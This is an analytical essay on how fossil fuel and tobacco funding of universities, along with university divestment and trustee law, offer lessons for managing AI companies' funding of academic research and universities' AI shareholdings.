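Oil, gas and coal companies have had ties to universities since at least the 1920s, and they still fund a good deal of campus research. Like AI companies, and unlike cigarette makers, they sell something universities need, since every campus uses energy and few now operate without AI. Much of the research on both industries is therefore about how far to rely on them, how fast to change and what to do about the damage.

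### Gas in the reports of university energy centres

Natural gas burns more cleanly than coal, and its producers have promoted it as a fuel to use while the world builds wind and solar power. But it is mostly methane, which leaks from wells and pipelines and is at least 28 times as potent a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide. Officials weighing these facts often read reports from university energy centres. Most of these reports are not peer-reviewed.

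Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, studied 26 such centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They used the donors named on websites and in reports to judge how much each centre depended on fossil fuel companies. Many centres named no donors. Those at Columbia, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had received particularly large sums. The researchers then ran 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned an energy source through VADER, a program that uses a dictionary to score words as positive or negative and combines the scores into one number for each sentence, from −1 to +1.

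Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about gas than about renewable energy. Their sentences about gas were as positive as those of the American Gas Association, which promotes it. Centres that depended less on the industry wrote more positively about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas. The heavily funded centres also wrote more positively about companies that gave them money. Only 23 per cent of the reports that MIT, Columbia and Stanford published from 2009 to 2020 acknowledged any funder.

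The strongest criticism came from one of the centres. Jason Bordoff, founding director of Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, and the Columbia economist Geoffrey Heal replied to Douglas Almond, who also teaches at Columbia, and his co-authors. *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) pointed out that VADER measures the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. VADER gave a strongly positive score of 0.735 to a test sentence in which everyone was happy to be free of natural gas. About a third of the 1,556 gas "sentences" from the centre were scraps of tables, footnotes and page headers, and VADER scored almost 80 per cent of these as positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in the same 1,556 items, it rated 24 per cent positive and most of the rest neutral, whereas VADER had rated 68 per cent positive.

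This is fair criticism of the tool, but it doesn't settle the question, because the study compared centres with one another. Suppose VADER rated 68 per cent of Columbia's gas sentences positive and 60 per cent of another centre's, and both figures were 44 points too high. The true figures would be 24 and 16 per cent, and the gap would still be 8 points. The gap would disappear only if VADER overrated Columbia's reports more than the others, perhaps because they contained more tables. Bordoff and Heal rescored only the Columbia sentences, so we can't tell from their figures whether it did.

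Bordoff and Heal's objection to the comparison group is harder to answer. The Columbia centre writes about pipelines, wars and energy markets, while many of the other centres study sustainability. A report on Russian gas exports will describe gas differently from one on methane leaks, whoever pays for it. They also noted that the study found no favourable tone towards oil, although most of the donors earn more from oil than from gas. This weakens the study less than it might seem, because few people present oil as a climate solution, and donors have more to gain from favourable coverage of gas.

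Companies may give money to centres that already think well of gas, so even a perfect measure of tone would not show whether funding changed what the centres wrote. The AI studies have the same selection problem. Almond and colleagues did not claim to have shown cause and effect. A later study could improve on theirs by asking readers to rate reports on the same question from centres with different funders, without telling them where each report came from.

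### The wider evidence on energy research

Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues (2024), in *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, searched for everything published in English on the industry's ties to universities. They found 35 publications from 2003 to 2023, of which 14 were academic and 21 were reports by campaign groups, students and staff. Most describe the ties, and only three of the academic publications evaluate consequences, including the study of gas by Almond and colleagues. Hiltner and colleagues write that this study found the money had "measurably biased" reports, which is more than the study's data can support, and they name Harvard where the study examined Columbia.

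In the review's most striking example, which comes from law, Exxon paid a Harvard law professor to write about why punitive damages awards were inappropriate while it was appealing against a $5 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. The legal scholar Shireen Barday later examined law review articles on punitive damages from 1992 to 2007 that named an outside funder. Articles with university or government funding overwhelmingly defended the awards, while those with corporate funding opposed them. Exxon's lawyers cited the Exxon-funded articles without mentioning the funding, and courts at all levels cited them too. Nobody seems to have compared articles on AI developers' liability for harm by funding source, though the method would work just as well.

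In some cases, there is direct evidence of a company's role in the research. Emails released under a freedom of information request showed that the coal company TransAlta had helped assign, review and publicise research by a public health professor at the University of Alberta. The professor reported, contrary to earlier research, that coal plants did not harm local residents' health, and TransAlta used the finding to lobby against closing the plants.

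Public funding did not always counterbalance industry funding. Among federally funded energy and environmental researchers at the Universities of Alberta and Calgary, 52 per cent worked on subjects related to fossil fuels, while 15 per cent worked on renewable energy, biofuels or energy efficiency. Governments that want an industry to grow may fund much the same research as the industry does, and many governments now want their AI industries to grow.

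### Shares and research money

In March 2021 Harvard's president, Lawrence Bacow, defended the university's fossil fuel investments as consistent with its duties. That September he announced that Harvard did not consider such investments prudent. By then its investment arm held no direct stakes in companies that explore for fossil fuels. It planned to let its remaining fossil fuel interests, held through private funds, run out, but set no date. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff point out that Harvard justified the decision mainly on financial grounds, so it was not clearly a divestment in the strict sense of selling for reasons other than return. The decision did not extend to academic ties with the industry, and the founder of Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme sat on the board of the oil company ConocoPhillips until 2023.

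Princeton went further in 2022, when its trustees voted to dissociate from 90 companies in thermal coal and tar sands, the most polluting parts of the industry, partly because of concern about corporate disinformation (Princeton University, *Princeton dissociates from segments of fossil fuel industry*, 2022). Dissociation meant refusing the companies' grants and gifts as well as avoiding their shares. According to The Nation's *Princeton Activists Just Won a Historic Victory for Climate Research*, the university had received $26 million in research money from fossil fuel companies in five years, and the 90 companies included a current funder, ExxonMobil. Princeton's investment company, Princo, also decided to sell its shares in all publicly traded fossil fuel companies. The university had about $1.7 billion invested in the industry.

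Princeton later pulled back from both steps. In October 2024 it decided to accept research money from the listed companies again if the project had environmental benefits. *Princeton University to allow research grants from fossil fuel companies* (Brinded, 2024) quotes the university's explanation that the ban had had "a disparate and unfair impact across our faculty". The list kept growing, to more than 1,700 companies by January 2026, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton Reverses Course on Fossil Fuel Divestment*. In 2026 Princo gave up the wider sale of fossil fuel shares. Its *Update on Net-Zero Endowment Goal* says that the sale had been voluntary and that dissociation had never required it.

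The grants came to about $5 million a year, compared with $1.7 billion in investments, yet Princeton relaxed the ban on grants first. A university that sells shares reinvests the money and loses only the difference in returns, which it spreads over its whole budget. When it refuses a grant, it loses the full amount, and the loss falls on a few laboratories whose staff know which doctoral students they will be unable to pay. Researchers also see a ban on grants as a limit on their own freedom. *President Paxson Response to ACURM Sunrise Report* notes that a committee at Brown University would not recommend refusing fossil fuel research money without a faculty vote.

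For AI, the most instructive part of Princeton's policy may be its exception for environmentally beneficial projects. This exception allows funding for work such as capturing carbon from power stations, which could help the climate and also help companies keep selling fuel. A university that took AI companies' money only for safety research would be accepting it for the subject on which independence matters most, even though this would seem the most innocent kind of funding.

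MIT has taken neither step. It has a policy against divestment, and its Energy Initiative is among the centres that received particularly large sums from oil and gas companies. According to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*, MIT did not respond to a question about how it limits the bias that such gifts can create. MIT once deliberately held extra fossil fuel investments to offset rises in its energy bills, but has since dropped that strategy. A university with large bills for AI services could make the same argument for holding AI shares.

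Stanford also dealt with investments and research money separately. Its trustees rejected blanket fossil fuel divestment in 2016 and 2020, partly because society needs the fuels and the university uses them, though in 2020 they endorsed excluding thermal coal and tar sands. A committee of professors later took up research money in the *DRAFT Report of the Committee on Funding for Energy Research and Education* (Brest, Satz and colleagues, 2024).

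### What trustees may do

American law gives a university's trustees much more freedom over grants than over investments. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff argue that trustees may sell shares for a non-financial reason only if the sale serves the university's charitable purpose, which for most universities is research and education, and its effect on the whole portfolio is reasonable in light of that purpose.

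Most large endowments contain many gifts for specific purposes. The university holds each gift in trust, and trust law requires it to act only for that gift's purpose. Acting partly for another reason breaks this rule even if the fund loses no money. Harvard would therefore have to show that selling a company's shares served more than 14,000 funds, including perhaps a chair in astronomy and a scholarship in classics. The rules for unrestricted money are looser and might allow a sale that costs the endowment very little, but universities usually invest both kinds of money in one pool. Trustees who break these rules could have to repay the loss themselves.

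The law makes an exception for conduct so abhorrent that no charity should profit from it. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think a court would want evidence of a clear public policy, such as the American sanctions against South Africa under apartheid. There is no comparable policy against owning AI shares. Of the 25 largest university endowments, they found only three that had openly and broadly divested from fossil fuels (Princeton's, Yale's and the University of California's), and they think all three probably broke the law.

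Refusing a grant or gift counts as running the university's academic programme, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions if the board followed a rational process. By this account, Princeton's ban on grants, which upset its faculty, was legally safe, but its sale of shares was risky.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff read the law strictly, and they oppose divestment on policy grounds in a companion article. They acknowledge that there is little case law. One authoritative summary of American charity law allows boards to consider social concerns if expected returns do not fall, but Schanzenbach and Sitkoff reject that position. Still, their account explains why universities describe these sales in financial terms, since a board that sells for reasons of risk and return is legally safe.

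They also doubt that selling shares affects the company. Another investor buys them at about the same price. American university endowments hold about $1 trillion in total, and investors trade more than $500 billion of shares on US markets on an average day. Harvard's remaining SpaceX stake of $1.3 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of the company. A private company that depends on a few investors could be more vulnerable, but a leading AI company can easily find others.

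### Selling to remove the conflict

A university might sell its AI shares for a different reason, to make its own research more credible. This works even if the sale doesn't affect the company. If Michigan no longer owned part of OpenAI, readers of a Michigan study of ChatGPT would have one less reason to doubt it, even if the buyer didn't care about safety.

The legal case for such a sale is stronger than for most divestments, because trustworthy research is part of a university's purpose. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff suggest asking whether the university could have spent money directly on the same goal. It could pay an outside monitor to protect a study from its own financial interests, so accepting a slightly lower return for the same protection seems defensible. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also predict that a court would let the Sierra Club, an environmental charity, avoid oil shares even though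 this would not hurt the oil companies. However, the chair in astronomy gains nothing from more credible AI research, and trustees must compare a sale with cheaper remedies, such as disclosure or outside review.

The argument is strongest for a single large stake, which a board can often reduce on financial grounds alone. Trustees have a duty to diversify, and a holding worth a tenth of the endowment is a risk whatever the company makes. Michigan could sell part of its OpenAI stake for that reason when it gets the chance, which would also reduce its conflict of interest.

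Selling a stake in an AI company does not end the company's grants to the university, or remove the conflict created by any other AI investments the university keeps. The sale could also create a new secondary interest. A university that sold because it considered AI dangerous would have publicly taken a side, and might not welcome a finding by its own researchers that the danger was exaggerated. The board would avoid this if it explained the sale as a way to protect the university's researchers.

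### Index funds and shares that cannot yet be sold

Index funds are the biggest practical obstacle to divestment. Yale bars more than 100 fossil fuel companies from its endowment but allows index funds, and one of the funds it holds includes Exxon and Chevron. The University of California's own index fund excludes fossil fuels and tobacco. The university announced in 2020 that its portfolios were free of fossil fuels, but in 2024 a student journalist found that it had continued to vote shares in Exxon Mobil and Chevron.

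Excluding AI companies from a university's investments would cost more than excluding oil companies. Energy companies made up 3.4 per cent of the S&P 500 index in early 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia are among the index's largest members, and many of its other companies sell AI or build it into their products. The usual ethical funds do not avoid AI companies. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff looked at a Fidelity "sustainability" index fund in which those three companies made up a third of the value. A university that switched to it to avoid oil would own more of the AI industry than before. The fund charged 0.11 per cent a year, compared with 0.015 per cent for Fidelity's fund of the whole American market, or $95,000 more a year on $100 million.

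A broad index fund also creates a weak conflict, since it holds the competitors too. Universities could reasonably leave these funds alone and concentrate on direct stakes and large individual holdings.

Some of those stakes can't be sold yet. Michigan's is in a private company, and early investors in a newly listed company may have to wait for a lockup to end. When Princeton could not immediately sell holdings in fossil fuel companies, it bought hedges, investments that gain when the companies lose value. A university that fully hedges its stake in a company has almost nothing to gain or lose financially from its own research on that company.

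Hedging is harder for AI investments. OpenAI has no listed shares to bet against, and a bet against Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, would be a poor match because most of Microsoft's business is elsewhere. Lockup agreements also usually forbid hedging. Harvard's approach to private oil funds, making no new commitments and waiting, leaves the conflict in place for years. A university in this position can at least disclose the stake, promise to sell by a set date after a listing, and keep the officials who manage it away from decisions about AI research.

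### Tobacco, fossil fuels and AI compared

| | Tobacco | Fossil fuels | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the harm | Settled: smoking kills many users | Settled that burning them warms the climate; the pace of change and the role of gas are disputed | Some present harms are documented; experts disagree widely about catastrophe |
| What companies said in public | Denied the harm for decades | Denied it, then argued for slower action | Warn of future catastrophe, but often dispute harm from their own products |
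| University stakes | Usually a small part of the endowment | Once over 10% at Dartmouth and the University of Southern California, later under 5% | About 3% in listed shares at Harvard; perhaps a tenth in OpenAI alone at Michigan |
| Dependence on company tools | Almost none | Some, though satellites can measure methane leaks | High for work inside the leading models, lower for tests of public chatbots |
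| Public money available instead | Plenty, from health agencies and charities | Plenty, though some of it favours fossil fuels | More than company money in papers up to 2022, but seldom enough to train large models |

Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept the comparison and think technology is the harder case, because the companies control the evidence. They ask readers to imagine that oil companies alone had the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and good legal reasons to keep it private. This analogy fits social media better than AI, since anyone can question a chatbot and record the answers. But only the company has data on how millions of people use its chatbot, and a study of emotional dependence would need that data.

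People who reject the comparison usually point to AI's benefits or to existing academic criticism of it. Cigarettes did almost no good, while AI may speed up medicine and science, so a university that takes AI money is not obviously helping to sell a harmful product. Kumar's argument that most academic writing on AI is already critical also counts against the comparison. The fossil fuel case weakens the argument from benefits, because oil and gas were also enormously useful, which gave the companies more reason to shape research on the costs.

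The difference in evidence of deception is a better reason for caution about the comparison. Universities that banned tobacco money could cite internal documents showing what the money was for. Some documents also exist for fossil fuels. In 2017 a public relations firm advised BP that Princeton could be a useful partner for "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon", and BP was still sponsoring a climate programme there in 2024. Nothing comparable has come out about AI companies' grants to universities, and it may never, but tobacco research looked legitimate for decades before the lawsuits.

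### Bias when the companies warn of danger

Cigarette companies paid for research partly to keep people doubting that smoking was harmful. Leading AI companies have instead warned that their product could be dangerous. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These companies would gain little by paying academics to deny that AI is dangerous, so any influence of their money is more likely to show in which dangers academics study and which remedies they recommend.

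The gas study is a better model for AI companies' funding of research than the tobacco reviews. The energy centres did not deny climate change. If their funding influenced them at all, it made them more favourable to gas, which their donors sold as a remedy. AI companies can sell safer models, monitoring tools and testing services, but they cannot sell a decision to wait. Their money might therefore favour research on safeguards over research on slower development, smaller models or bans on particular uses. A researcher could do excellent work on safeguards for a whole career without asking whether the product should have been released.

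Funding could also favour research on dangers that come from users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call one version of this "industrial distraction", meaning sound research that draws attention to causes other than the product. Coca-Cola funded work on inactivity and obesity, and fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints. The AI equivalent would be to favour research on criminals who misuse chatbots over research on how companies design them. This bias would be hard to object to because research on misuse is valuable in its own right.

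A company that warns about AI in general, even about extinction, may still be secretive about its own products. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions were to protect minors' privacy.

Company money could even lead academics to overestimate the risk. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar suggests that companies may fund research on existential risk because it supports the impression that their technology is historically powerful. Investors might like that impression, and an established company might welcome rules that a smaller rival could not afford to follow. If so, a university that owned shares in those companies would benefit financially from alarm about AI.

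These possibilities conflict, so almost any pattern in the research could seem to confirm one of them. A more charitable explanation is that the companies mean what they say. A warning is riskier for a company than a denial because it invites regulation, and many people at these companies worked on AI risk before they joined. Someone who believes that catastrophe is likely will naturally fund research on preventing it. But sincere funders still choose which subjects to fund, so their grants could leave the same gaps.

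The evidence so far does not favour one explanation. Strauss and colleagues found that company researchers concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, which fits the idea that companies prefer technical remedies. But university researchers paid equally little attention to persuasion and addiction, and a shortage of user data could explain that just as well as money could.

Almond and colleagues' design could be adapted to test this, with some corrections. Researchers would collect policy reports on the same topic, such as chatbots for teenagers, from institutes with different amounts of company funding. Readers who did not know the source would record which harms each report discussed and whether it recommended a technical fix, a legal duty or a limit on sales. If the institutes with company funding recommended mostly technical fixes, researchers would then check what their staff had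 written before the funding began.
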